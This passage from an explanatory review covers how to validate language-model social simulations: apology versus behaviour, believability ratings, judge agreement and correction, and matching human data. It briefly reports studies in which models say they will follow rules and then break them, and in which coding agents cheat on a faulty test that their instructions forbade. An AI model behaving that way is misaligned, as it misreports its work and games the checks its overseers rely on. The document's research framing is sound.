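This is reasonable evidence that the lake poses the right kind of dilemma, but it doesn't show that language-model villagers respond to it as people do. The villagers did not even consistently match the rule-based agents, whose mixed villages did best in the rich lake. The altruism check also has a problem, because the text describes altruists as more willing to punish, but the parameter list gives them at most a 10 per cent chance of punishing a violator, compared with 40 to 50 per cent for selfish agents.

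### Apology without change

A recent experiment supports Anagnou and Salge's warning about empty apologies. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) recorded words and actions separately in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same model. They told the agents the result of the previous round, let each decide whether to apologise, showed each the other's decision, and then asked both for their next move. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its partner had exploited it, then defected even when the partner cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even when both sides had cooperated.

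In a second experiment, agents could offer to take over part of the other agent's penalty. After one agent had cheated the other, apologies with such an offer led to mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for Claude or Mistral. The offers did not change the next round's payoffs, so even these offers may have been closer to words than to a real sacrifice.

To see why the counts have to stay separate, suppose customers in the café object to a smoker on 40 occasions. Each time, the researcher notes whether the smoker apologises and where that person next smokes.

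| | Next cigarette outside | Next cigarette inside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker apologises | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| Smoker says nothing | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 18 | 22 | 40 |

Of the 40 smokers, 32 (80 per cent) apologised, which counts as stated compliance, and 18 (45 per cent) changed what they did, which counts as actual compliance. A repair rate that accepts either an apology or a change would be 36 out of 40, or 90 per cent, twice the rate of actual compliance. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, subtracts actual from stated compliance, which here gives 35 points. This understates the share of smokers who apologised but stayed, which is 45 per cent, because the four who went outside without apologising offset four of them. Apologising did not predict a change in behaviour here, since 44 per cent of those who apologised changed what they did, compared with 50 per cent of those who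 did not apologise.

Shin's own results are more extreme. All ten times, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, agreed to open a set of files one by one but then processed them in a batch. Removing the tools that allowed this shortcut raised compliance from 0 to 75 per cent, so the gap between agreeing and complying depended on the available tools as well as on the model.

Stated commitment may not even help to tell models apart. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), every model in every condition stated a firm commitment to the rules, but between 2.9 and 6.2 per cent of runs then broke them under pressure. The gap between stated commitment and behaviour was therefore just the violation rate.

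A researcher also has to check whether the agent chose to make the promise and whether it could keep it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, found that nine models departed from a publicly announced move in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. But the researchers had assigned the announcements and told the models to maximise their payout, so this is weak evidence about promises that agents choose to make. *Empty Commitments* (2026) deals with promises that an agent could never have kept, such as a promise to do something later, when it will no longer be running.

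Even a real change in behaviour after a rebuke might have happened without it. Almost every breach in SCENE drew some reaction, so there is no group of unrebuked breaches for comparison. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how to create a comparison group, though it tests disapproval of a teammate's breach rather than the agent's own. Programming agents faced a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Vaid showed them the same cheat by a teammate and varied only its label. When the cheat was marked as accepted, 96 per cent of agents running one OpenAI model copied it. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68 per cent did.

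The disapproval had an effect, but most agents still cheated, perhaps because the teammate's code had shown them how. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Anagnou and Salge propose a related test in which the researcher makes the sanctions harsher. If this changes only the agent's apologies, the sanctions don't affect anything the agent acts as if it cares about.

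*PAVE* (2026), which reviews work on authority and punishment among language-model agents, found no study that withdrew enforcement partway through a simulation to see whether compliance recovered. Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off in their simulated lake, but only for the rule-based agents.

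## What do ratings by people and by language models show?

A log of moves can show that Carlos went outside to smoke, but not whether his apology sounded like something a person would say. To judge that, researchers ask people or another language model to rate the agents. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 122 papers on role-playing agents in *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation*, note that human ratings are costly and subjective, while model ratings are fast but may not match what people think.

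### The believability test

Park and colleagues, who built Smallville, described the best-known test of this kind in *Generative Agents* (2023). They let 25 agents live in the town for two simulated days, then interviewed them about what they knew about themselves, what they remembered and planned, how they would react to a surprise such as a burning breakfast, and what they had concluded about other people.

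The agents could draw on three kinds of stored text: observations, plans, and reflections, which are general conclusions the model forms from its observations. To measure how much each kind contributed, the researchers also collected answers with some or all of these kinds switched off. For a human comparison, they paid online workers, a different one for each agent, to watch a replay of the agent's life, look through its memory and answer in character.

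Each of 100 evaluators then watched a replay of one agent and ranked the five versions of its answers from most to least believable. The researchers converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a system that Xbox Live uses to rank players.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Human workers | 22.95 |
| No stored text at all | 21.21 |

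Two versions with the same score should each win about half of their comparisons. On TrueSkill's standard settings, the full agent's seven-point lead over the human workers corresponds to winning about seven in eight comparisons against them. All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the human workers and the agent with no stored text.

In 2023, this was good evidence that memory mattered. The agent with no stored text represented how researchers had built such characters until then, and each addition made the answers more believable. The test does not show that the agents were more human than people, because the workers were strangers playing a game character after watching a replay. Park and colleagues say they did not intend the workers' answers to represent the best that people can do. They replaced four of the 25 sets of human answers that were incoherent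 or out of character.

The paper also reports that the full agent beat the one with no stored text by eight standard deviations. The standard deviation here is TrueSkill's uncertainty about each score. This uncertainty shrinks as more evaluators take part, so the figure is a poor measure of how strongly people preferred the full agent.

Agents that gave believable interviews could still behave oddly. Some walked into a dormitory bathroom that was already occupied, or into shops after closing time. One agent, Isabella, invited 12 others to a Valentine's Day party, and five came. Four of the seven who stayed away said in interviews that they were interested, but they had not planned to go.

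The agents were also too agreeable. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading that had nothing to do with her character, and she later said that she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to do what people ask. In a study of norms in Smallville, agents this agreeable would seldom refuse a norm. Ratings can miss this problem because an evaluator who sees one response at a time has no reason to mark down a polite acceptance.

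### Rating the café one step at a time

Ren and colleagues asked 30 people to evaluate their café. Each evaluator took the role of one agent from three of the five runs, read its description, watched a replay of its two days and filled in a questionnaire about eight steps in the software. For each question, the evaluator saw 20 randomly chosen pairs of inputs and outputs, such as a conversation and the norm the model had extracted from it. The evaluator then rated the output from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

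The mean rating was 5.63, between "somewhat agree" and "agree". Creating the campaigners' opening norms scored highest, at 6.44, followed by planning (6.43) and acting (6.40). Finding norms in an agent's observations (5.13) and checking new norms before storing them (5.14) scored lowest. Evaluators complained that agents sometimes repeated a thought instead of drawing a norm from it.

The top score probably comes from very few evaluators. Only campaigners create opening norms, and the three runs contain nine campaigners, so at most nine evaluators could have had a norm to rate. Each evaluator also gave a single score for three questions, namely whether the norm's importance was right, whether it fitted the agent's description and whether its type was correct. The planning score has the same weakness as the café's compliance rate, because the planning prompt already contained the norms.

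The questionnaire also had no comparison condition. Park and colleagues showed evaluators answers produced with and without reflections, so they could say that reflections improved the answers. But nobody rated a café without CRSEC, or one in which people had written the plans, so it is hard to know whether a rating of 5.63 is good.

Even a perfect score would not show that the café resembles a human one, because each evaluator followed a single agent. Suppose that three in ten real smokers would give in after two complaints. An evaluator who watches Carlos or any other smoker give in sees something that some real smokers do. All the evaluators could therefore honestly award a 7 even if every smoker in the café gave in, which is far more than the three in ten who would in real life.

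*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) describes this as a common confusion between validating an agent and validating a simulation. It cites Larooij and Törnberg's review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), in which 22 of 35 papers relied mainly on people or language models judging believability. The review includes the café study in its sample and classes such judgements as subjective validation, as opposed to statistical comparison with human data.

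Evaluators can also be wrong about what is realistic. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) reports that fluent and assertive writing leads them to overrate a text's quality. A scene can also be convincing without being typical. A customer who confronts every smoker is a believable character, but many customers in a real café might say nothing. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that language models expect more punishment and intervention in response to norm violations, and less restraint and sympathy, than people do.

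### How a language model scores behaviour

Some early LLM judges were used for much the same task as the human evaluators. *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024) had GPT-4 rate how human a Smallville-style agent's daily schedule looked, from 1 (most like an AI) to 5 (most like a human). GPT-4 also rated dialogue, and its explanations mention contractions and typing errors, which are features of the writing rather than the character's behaviour. In *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city travel, Liu, Li and Ma used an LLM judge to compare agents with human annotators playing the same roles, and report that the agents were competitive. If the judge and the agents have learned the same mistaken idea of how people behave, a test like this won't reveal it.

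A narrower question makes such mistakes less likely. In *LoSoNA* (2026), Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki show a model a group chat with an unstated norm and ask it for one reply. They give the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the chat, the reply, a plain statement of the norm, and examples of a compliant and a non-compliant answer. They instruct it to work out what the last message invites, decide what the norm requires in response, and check whether the reply does that. A reply can be awkward or unhelpful and still comply. The judge must give its evidence and a short explanation before it answers true or false.

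To score a longer transcript, the judge also needs a rubric that sets how serious a breach must be to count. Under one rubric that Ye and Steinhardt use for chatbots, dull or slightly inaccurate answers don't count as violations, but an unjustified refusal can if the request was clearly harmless. Changing that threshold would change the violation rate even if behaviour stayed the same. *Cultural Compass* (2026) uses one prompt to list the norms relevant to a conversation and another to check for violations of them. If the first prompt leaves out a norm, the second can't detect a breach of it.

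### How well do judges agree with people?

The simplest check is percentage agreement, the share of items to which the judge and a person give the same label. It can be misleading when one label is rare. If 5 of 100 cigarettes break the smoking ban, a judge that never reports a violation agrees with people 95 per cent of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* allows for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

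κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the person each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the judge that never reports a violation would get 0, which means agreement no better than chance.

Winiarek and colleagues checked their judge by labelling 100 of the replies themselves.

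| | Judge: complies | Judge: breaches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: complies | 26 | 12 | 38 |
| Person: breaches | 3 | 59 | 62 |
| Total | 29 | 71 | 100 |

The person and the judge agreed on 85 of the 100 replies. Chance agreement would be 0.38 × 0.29 + 0.62 × 0.71 = 0.55, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.67. The judge was too strict. In 12 of the 15 disagreements, it failed a reply that the person had passed.

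Other recent judges perform similarly. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two judges decided whether models' answers fitted documented cultural norms. They agreed with human annotators on 86 and 87 per cent of labels, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.73, and they too were stricter than people in most of the disagreements. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which looks for rubric violations in chatbot answers, reports 87 per cent agreement between judge and people (kappa 0.71) and 89 per cent agreement among people (kappa 0.76). The human figures help in interpreting the judge's kappa, which would be disappointing if people agreed almost perfectly.

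Judges can also be too lenient. The best model in the earlier test on household stories missed half the violations, and Ye and Steinhardt's first judge flagged too few. The length of the record also matters. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judges with three annotators on 200 cases from coding agents. The judges did well on specific checks, such as whether an agent had used excessive resources, but struggled to decide whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log. A judge could spot a cigarette in the café from a single scene, but it would need an agent's whole history to decide whether the agent returns favours. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions over several turns, the judge caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns.

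### Do judges favour their own model?

Language-model judges often prefer text from their own model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked medical answers, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1 per cent of judgements did this. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 per cent of the bias. The paper also cites work by Pombal and colleagues in which the preference persisted under fully objective rubrics.

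An experiment in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) helps to explain why hiding the names achieved so little. Ten models judged sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. With no labels, the models did not favour their own selections. When the researchers labelled a selection as the judge's own, its score rose, and when they labelled it as another's, its score fell, whoever had really made it. Judges therefore react to labels, but the medical result suggests that much of the bias comes from the text itself. (Some of an apparent preference may also be deserved. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that a simple comparison can mix favouritism with real differences in quality.)

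If the same model runs every agent and also acts as judge, favouritism towards its own output may raise all the scores without much affecting a comparison between two café designs. It matters more in a comparison between models, where it gives one of them an advantage. Gemini 3.1 Pro was both the judge in LoSoNA and one of the eight models tested, and it came first when the prompt hinted that there might be a norm. Winiarek and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score the replies again, and the overall pattern did not change.

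### Correcting the violation rate

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its total. *Sensitivity* is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of compliant occasions that it passes. The judge's observed violation rate combines correct flags with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

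Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and reports violations on 25 per cent of occasions. The true rate is (0.25 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.7, or about 7 per cent. With 1,000 occasions, the numbers look like this:

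| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 64 | 7 | 71 |
| Compliant | 186 | 743 | 929 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Almost three quarters of the flags are false alarms. The judge wrongly flags only one in five compliant occasions, but compliant occasions far outnumber violations.

Errors like these can also make a change over time look smaller. If the true violation rate in the café fell from 40 per cent to zero, this judge would report a fall from 48 per cent to 20. Readers would conclude that a fifth of smokers still ignored a ban that everyone was obeying. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For this judge, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 67 per cent.

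The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which have to come from human labels. Suppose people label another 200 occasions chosen at random, find 14 violations, and confirm that the judge's sensitivity is about 0.9 and its specificity about 0.8. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95 per cent interval for the true rate from zero to about 17 per cent, while the 200 human labels alone give an interval from about 4 to 11 per cent. With a judge this weak and violations this rare, the researchers would do better to ignore the judge's 1,000 verdicts and report the human labels.

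Another way to combine the two, PPI++, starts from the violation rate in the human sample. It then adjusts that rate by part of the difference between the judge's rate on all the other occasions and its rate on the human sample. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), Fiedler finds that this method works better when the judge is weak.

A judge's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler had Mistral Large mark answers to biology questions from two models. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, where zero means the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Fiedler also found that applying one set of error rates to both models can reverse a comparison, making the less accurate model appear clearly more accurate.

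The LoSoNA results have a similar problem. In the sample of 100 replies, the judge wrongly marked 12 of the 38 compliant replies, or 32 per cent, as violations. At that rate, a model that always followed the norm would appear to break it about a third of the time. But when the prompt hinted at a norm, the judge marked only 16 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies and 19 per cent of Claude Fable 5's as violations, so the correction would give both models a negative violation rate. The sample may be too small, or the judge may raise fewer false alarms on these models' replies than on the others'. To find out, researchers would need to label a separate sample for each model.

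No correction helps when a judge reports no violations at all. *Catching One in Five* describes such a case, in which the judge's output alone doesn't show whether the agents behaved well or the judge failed to recognise their violations.

### What a sound protocol includes

Researchers should count actions directly wherever they can. In NormGym, Li and colleagues use a judge only to decide whether an agent has described the norm correctly. In the café, software could record where each cigarette was lit, and a judge would be needed only for questions such as whether a complaint was polite.

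For anything that does need a judge, people should label a random sample from every model and condition in the comparison. At least two people should label each item, so that readers can see how often people disagree. The labelers should not know the judge's verdict, the condition or the model, and the annotators for *The Culture Within* worked this way. Li and colleagues instead asked 30 people how far they agreed with the judge on 300 verdicts, and the median answer was 4 out of 5. This agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent labels, because people who have just read a verdict may be inclined to accept it.

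The judge should come from a different model family than the agents, and a second judge from another family is a useful check. Researchers should remove the models' names from the transcripts. They can also reduce the influence of writing style by giving the judge the simulation software's plain record of events, such as "09:12, Carlos lights a cigarette at the counter". This wouldn't work for norms about tone or wording, because the judge has to assess the style itself.

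The published results should include the full table of agreements and disagreements, because a reader can't calculate sensitivity or specificity from percentage agreement alone. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether reviewers of scientific papers had made similar points, corrected its results using a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97. The margin of error also has to reflect how the data are grouped. Because reviews of the same paper are related, the study calculated its intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers. The equivalent for a simulated society is to resample whole runs.

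## What counts as a match with human data?

An accurate count of what simulated agents do doesn't show that people would behave the same way. Researchers who report that their agents match human behaviour can mean anything from a loose resemblance to a successful forecast. The table lists seven standards for a match, roughly from weakest to strongest, using the example of a simulation of restaurant tipping after card machines start suggesting an amount.

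| Standard | What it would take in the tipping study |
|---|---|
| The result looks similar | Readers find the simulated diners realistic |
| Same direction, and statistically significant | Tips rise, as they do in real restaurants, by more than chance would explain |
| Equivalent level | The average tip is within a margin fixed in advance, say one percentage point, of the real average |
| Same distribution | The shares of diners who leave nothing, 10 per cent or 20 per cent are about right |
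| Same change over time | Tips jump and then drift back at the pace seen in real restaurants |
| Same mechanism | Simulated diners tip more for the reason real ones do, for instance because the waiter can see the screen |
| Successful prediction | The researcher publishes a forecast for a new type of machine, and real diners later bear it out |

The order is only rough, because a simulation can match the average human tip for the wrong reason, or show the same trend as the human data but start from the wrong level.

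### Resemblance

Many studies apply only the first standard. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), the journal version of the review mentioned earlier, classifies the evidence that 35 studies of interacting agents offer.

| Type of evidence | Studies using it as a main method | Studies using it as support |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement by people or a language model | 12 | 2 |
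| Resemblance to a well-known social pattern | 14 | 6 |
| Comparison with data from people | 12 | 4 |
| Comparison with a similar simulation | 2 | 5 |
| Internal consistency | 1 | 3 |

Some studies in the review have more than one main method. Twenty-two rely mainly on subjective evidence, usually someone's judgement or a resemblance to a known pattern, and 15 of those offer no other evidence. About half of all the studies include some objective comparison with outside data. One person classified all the studies, so someone else could have classified borderline cases differently. The review describes the café study by Ren and colleagues as a case study that draws analogies between events in the café and the adoption of norms in real societies.

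Most of the 35 studies base their results on a single run, partly because of cost. Larooij and Törnberg calculate that a run with 100 agents would have cost $5 on OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025 and $100 on a stronger one. Testing different settings over 1,000 runs would therefore have cost $5,000 or $100,000, depending on the model.

One way to judge a simulation is by its *operational validity*, which means whether it is accurate enough for its intended purpose. If the purpose is to study how an algorithm affects behaviour on social media, the researcher should check whether simulated users share posts and form ties as real users do. Checking whether their posts read like human ones is little help for this purpose.

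### Direction and significance

Published experiments give researchers a firmer standard to test against. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) describes a platform that turns published human studies into simulations, runs agents through them and applies a fixed statistical analysis. The analysis tests whether the agents reproduce effects that follow-up evidence supports, so the platform needs no human judges.

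The usual test of this kind compares an effect's direction and significance in model output with those in human data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews such tests, the largest of which covers 156 experiments in psychology and management. In that test, language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant in people.

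Those false positives can make a simulation useless for screening ideas. Suppose a restaurant chain has 100 ideas for raising tips, and 30 of them would have a significant effect on real diners. At the rates above, the simulation would approve about 24 of those 30 and 58 of the other 70. Only 30 per cent of the approved ideas would work, which is no better than picking at random. (Both rates are the highest that the study reports, so a given model may do better.)

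One likely cause is that simulated people are too much alike. Several studies have found that models' answers vary less than people's. If a suggested amount raises tips by two percentage points and real tips have a standard deviation of eight points, the effect is a quarter of a standard deviation. If simulated tips have a standard deviation of two points, the same rise is a whole standard deviation and will be significant even in a small sample.

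### The same level, within a margin

To compare levels, a researcher needs a human figure and a rule for how close is close enough. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) introduces SILICA, a benchmark that supplies both for five settings: a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a shared-pot game, a set of bargaining games, a number-choosing game and a game in which agents settle on a common name. Bin Tareaf tested twelve models in a total of 9,115 runs. All twelve are open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results are not direct evidence about frontier models.

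In the shared-pot game, each of four agents receives 20 points a round for ten rounds and decides how many to contribute. Each contributed point gives every member 0.4 points, so the group receives 1.6 in total but the contributor gets back only 0.4. People typically contribute about half in the first round, so SILICA uses 0.50 as the human reference value for that round, with a margin of 0.10 either way.

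Llama 3.1-8B's average first contribution was 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across 30 runs. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in that average, is 0.10 / √30, or about 0.018. The average is therefore 2.7 standard errors above 0.50. If the true average were 0.50, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred, so the difference is statistically significant by an ordinary t-test.

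An *equivalence test* asks whether the data would be surprising if the true difference were as large as the margin or larger. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) sets it out as two one-sided tests, both of which the model has to pass:

(*d* + *m*) / *SE* > *c*  and  (*d* − *m*) / *SE* < −*c*

Here *d* is the observed difference, *m* the margin, *SE* the standard error and *c* the critical value, about 1.70 for 30 runs. The two results are 8.2 and −2.7, so Llama passes. An equivalent method is to check that the 90 per cent interval for the difference lies inside the margin. It runs from 0.02 to 0.08, well short of 0.10. (The interval is 90 per cent and not 95 because each of the two tests allows a 5 per cent error.)

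The results of the t-test and the equivalence test are compatible. Llama gives more than people do, but by an amount that Bin Tareaf had decided in advance was too small to matter. With few runs, the t-test may detect no difference even though the equivalence test cannot rule out one large enough to matter, as the first row shows for an imaginary experiment with the same average and standard deviation.

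| Runs | 90 per cent interval for the difference | t-test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.05 to 0.15 | No difference found | Not passed |
| 30 | 0.02 to 0.08 | Difference found | Passed |

Five runs provide too little data to show either a match with human behaviour or a difference from it. A researcher might still report "no significant difference from human behaviour" and let readers take this for a match.

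The result depends on the margin, and Llama would fail if it were 0.05 instead of 0.10. Bin Tareaf deposited the margins publicly about three hours before the first run, so they can't have been chosen to suit the results, but that doesn't explain why 0.10 is the right figure. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which tests whether a language model can replace a human annotator, derives its margin from how much the human annotators differ from one another. The equivalent for the shared pot would be to base the margin on how much the average varies from one human experiment to another.

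SILICA also treats the human value as exact, although it comes from samples of people. If the 0.50 had a standard error of more than about 0.024, the interval would widen enough for Llama to fail. Three of the seven human reference values come from a single experiment each. The participants were mostly Western, many of them university students in Europe, North America and Israel, so a model could match all seven values and still predict behaviour poorly in other populations.

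### When "no effect" counts as a match

Researchers also apply equivalence tests to effects, such as how much a message changes people's intentions. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, show that a simulation can pass such a test without responding to the message at all. If the human effect is small and precisely measured, a flat prediction of zero falls within the margin. This happens whenever

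|*b*| + 1.645 × *SE* < *m*

where *b* is the human effect and *SE* its standard error. A researcher can check this before running any simulation.

One of their test cases is a social norms experiment that told Americans that 79 per cent of their compatriots think people should try to fight global warming. The message raised human participants' intentions to speak out about global warming by 0.007 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.028. A prediction of no effect is therefore off by 0.007, and adding 1.645 standard errors gives 0.053, so it was certain to pass with a margin of 0.10. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 played the participants, the effect was 0.028, which also passed.

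The message had a much larger effect on people's beliefs about the norm, which rose by 0.351 standard deviations, compared with only 0.065 in the simulation. Claude did reproduce one human pattern, in which the participants who had most underestimated support changed their beliefs the most. But a researcher who had measured only intentions would have reported a match and missed that the simulated participants' beliefs about the norm barely changed.

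The same problem affects older results. Shao and colleagues reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments, with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations. GPT-4 passed on 58, while predicting "no effect" every time would have passed on 72. GPT-4's predictions still carried some information about the effects, because they passed on 16 comparisons where the zero prediction failed. A model with no sensitivity to the experiments would have passed on fewer than two such comparisons.

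### Distributions and change over time

Averages hide differences between individuals. In SILICA, Qwen3-14B's first contribution averaged 0.50 to two decimal places in every run, which matches the human value. But a real group would probably include some people who gave very little and others who gave nearly everything.

For one game, SILICA compares the whole distribution of choices. Each player asks for a whole number of points from 11 to 20 and receives it, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. People most often choose 17. Bin Tareaf measures the gap between agents and people with the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance choices would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Dividing by the width of the scale puts it between 0 and 1.

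If half of real diners tip nothing and half tip 20 per cent, while every simulated diner tips 10 per cent, the averages are identical. But every simulated tip would have to move by ten points on a 20-point scale to match the real ones, so the distance is 0.5. In the number game, the closest model scored 0.062, so its choices were off by just over half a point on average. The furthest scored 0.637, or nearly six points. The paper doesn't set a distance that would count as a match, so these scores can be used to rank the models but not to decide whether any of them matches the human data.

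Norms develop over time, so a match at the start of a simulation is of limited use for studying them. SILICA tests whether behaviour moves in the human direction by more than 0.10 over the game, a lenient standard because it ignores the shape of the curve. Most models failed it in the shared-pot game. People's contributions usually fall to about 0.15 by the tenth round, but Llama 3.1-8B's rose to 0.97, even though it had passed the equivalence test in the first round. A stricter comparison would apply the equivalence test to every round.

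### The same mechanism

A simulation can produce the same curve as the human data for a different reason. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* simulates how cooperation might spread from person to person. Some of the rules the researchers gave the agents changed contributions in the first period, before any agent had seen what its partners did. Imitation could not have caused that change, but someone who looked only at the totals might have attributed it to imitation.

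In pattern-oriented modelling, an older approach, a simulation has to reproduce several patterns at once, because fewer mechanisms can explain them all than can explain just one. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* points out that language models make this approach harder. Researchers can read the rule an agent follows in a traditional simulation, but a generative agent's decisions depend on model weights that they can't inspect in the same way.

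Experimenters established mechanisms in people by changing one condition at a time, such as the cost of punishment or what each participant could see. Researchers can test for the same mechanisms in agents by making the same changes and checking whether behaviour responds in the same way and by a similar amount. Asking the agents for their reasons can't replace this test, because models' explanations can leave out things that influenced their answers, according to evidence cited by Hullman and colleagues.

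### SILICA's three grades

Bin Tareaf combines several of these standards into a scale for grading findings.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Exploratory | The finding appears in at least one model in the standard set-up |
| Robust | It also keeps its direction in at least 80 per cent of altered set-ups, in three or more model families, and does not reverse when the payoffs no longer reward the familiar human result |
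| Transferable | It also passes the equivalence test against the human value, and the transcripts fit the mechanism found in human experiments |

No finding reached the transferable grade. Only the formation of conventions was graded robust, and all other findings were graded exploratory. Bin Tareaf did not include the grading scale in the plan deposited before the runs, so its cut-offs carry less weight than the equivalence margins.

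A prediction about people needs the transferable grade, and arguably more, because that grade doesn't require forecasting new human data. The robust grade can be enough for research on AI agents themselves.

### Predicting new human data

A forecast made before the human experiment is the hardest standard to meet by accident, because neither the researcher nor the model can have seen the answer. It also addresses the problem that a match with past data in one setting may not carry over to another. Hullman and colleagues explain that small errors can seriously distort results if they vary with the condition being studied. Suppose real diners tip 10 per cent without a suggested amount and 12 per cent with one, while simulated diners tip 9 and 13. The simulation gets the overall average right and each figure is off by only one point, but it doubles the effect of suggesting an amount.

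Few researchers have made such forecasts. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, found three studies that tested simulations on data the model could not have seen, and none that publicly registered its predictions in advance. The paper recommends registering predictions this way and comparing them with forecasts from human experts.

Their paper is nevertheless the best-known case for optimism. They cite a test on 70 survey experiments in which GPT-4's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones after adjustment for measurement error, compared with 0.84 for predictions by members of the public. They also describe this as 91 per cent of the variation, but a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to about 83 per cent. In another study, researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans and used each transcript to simulate that person.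 The simulations predicted the participants' survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did.

Anthis and colleagues describe five obstacles and consider all of them tractable. Simulated people are too uniform, misrepresent some social groups, are too agreeable, reach human-like answers through non-human processes, and may fail in unfamiliar settings. Long interviews can add variety, and training on data from past experiments can make a model behave less like an assistant. Researchers can also ask the model to forecast what people will do instead of playing a person, which should make it less agreeable. Most studies had tried only a few of these methods, so Anthis and colleagues expected results to improve along with the models. They recommend simulations now for pilot and exploratory studies, where a false lead does little harm, and believe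 complete studies could follow.

Predictions can correlate highly with human results and still be far off on the size of the effects. GPT-4's predictions in the 70 experiments put the effects in roughly the right order but exaggerated them. Shao and colleagues calculate that its squared errors were only 10 per cent smaller than those from predicting no effect every time. After they rescaled the predictions using the other experiments, the reduction was 66 per cent. A researcher with some human data can therefore get much more accurate predictions from the same model than one with none.

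Larooij and Törnberg are much less hopeful and call validation a fundamental unresolved problem, though they too see a role for simulations in developing ideas. The two sides disagree partly because they consider different evidence. The successes that Anthis and colleagues cite come mainly from models that answer surveys or predict the results of experiments on individuals. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed only simulations in which agents influence one another, so they excluded the interview study. Bin Tareaf notes that even those interview-based agents did worse in interactive economic games. The optimistic results are good evidence of how well a model can predict one person's answer to a question, but simulations of norms also have to predict how people respond to one another over many rounds, and small errors in each response can add up.

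## Do conventions form and change in agent groups as they do in human groups?

Researchers have run almost the same naming game with people and with language-model agents, so it is a good test of whether simulated groups develop as human groups do. Both kinds of group usually settle on a shared name without a leader. But in agent groups, the choice of language model strongly affects which name the group adopts and how many dissenters it takes to replace it, and few of the results are close to the human ones.

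### How people settle on a name

The *naming game* tests whether a group can agree on a convention when its members only ever meet in pairs.

1. The software picks two members of the group at random.
2. Each chooses a name for the same thing, such as a face in a photograph, without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the names match, both earn a reward. If they differ, both pay a penalty.
4. Each player then sees what the other chose and can use that memory in later games.
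5. The software picks a new pair, and the game continues.

Players earn nothing extra if the whole group agrees, and they see only their own games. The game can show how a convention forms, but not whether anyone would follow a norm against their own interest.

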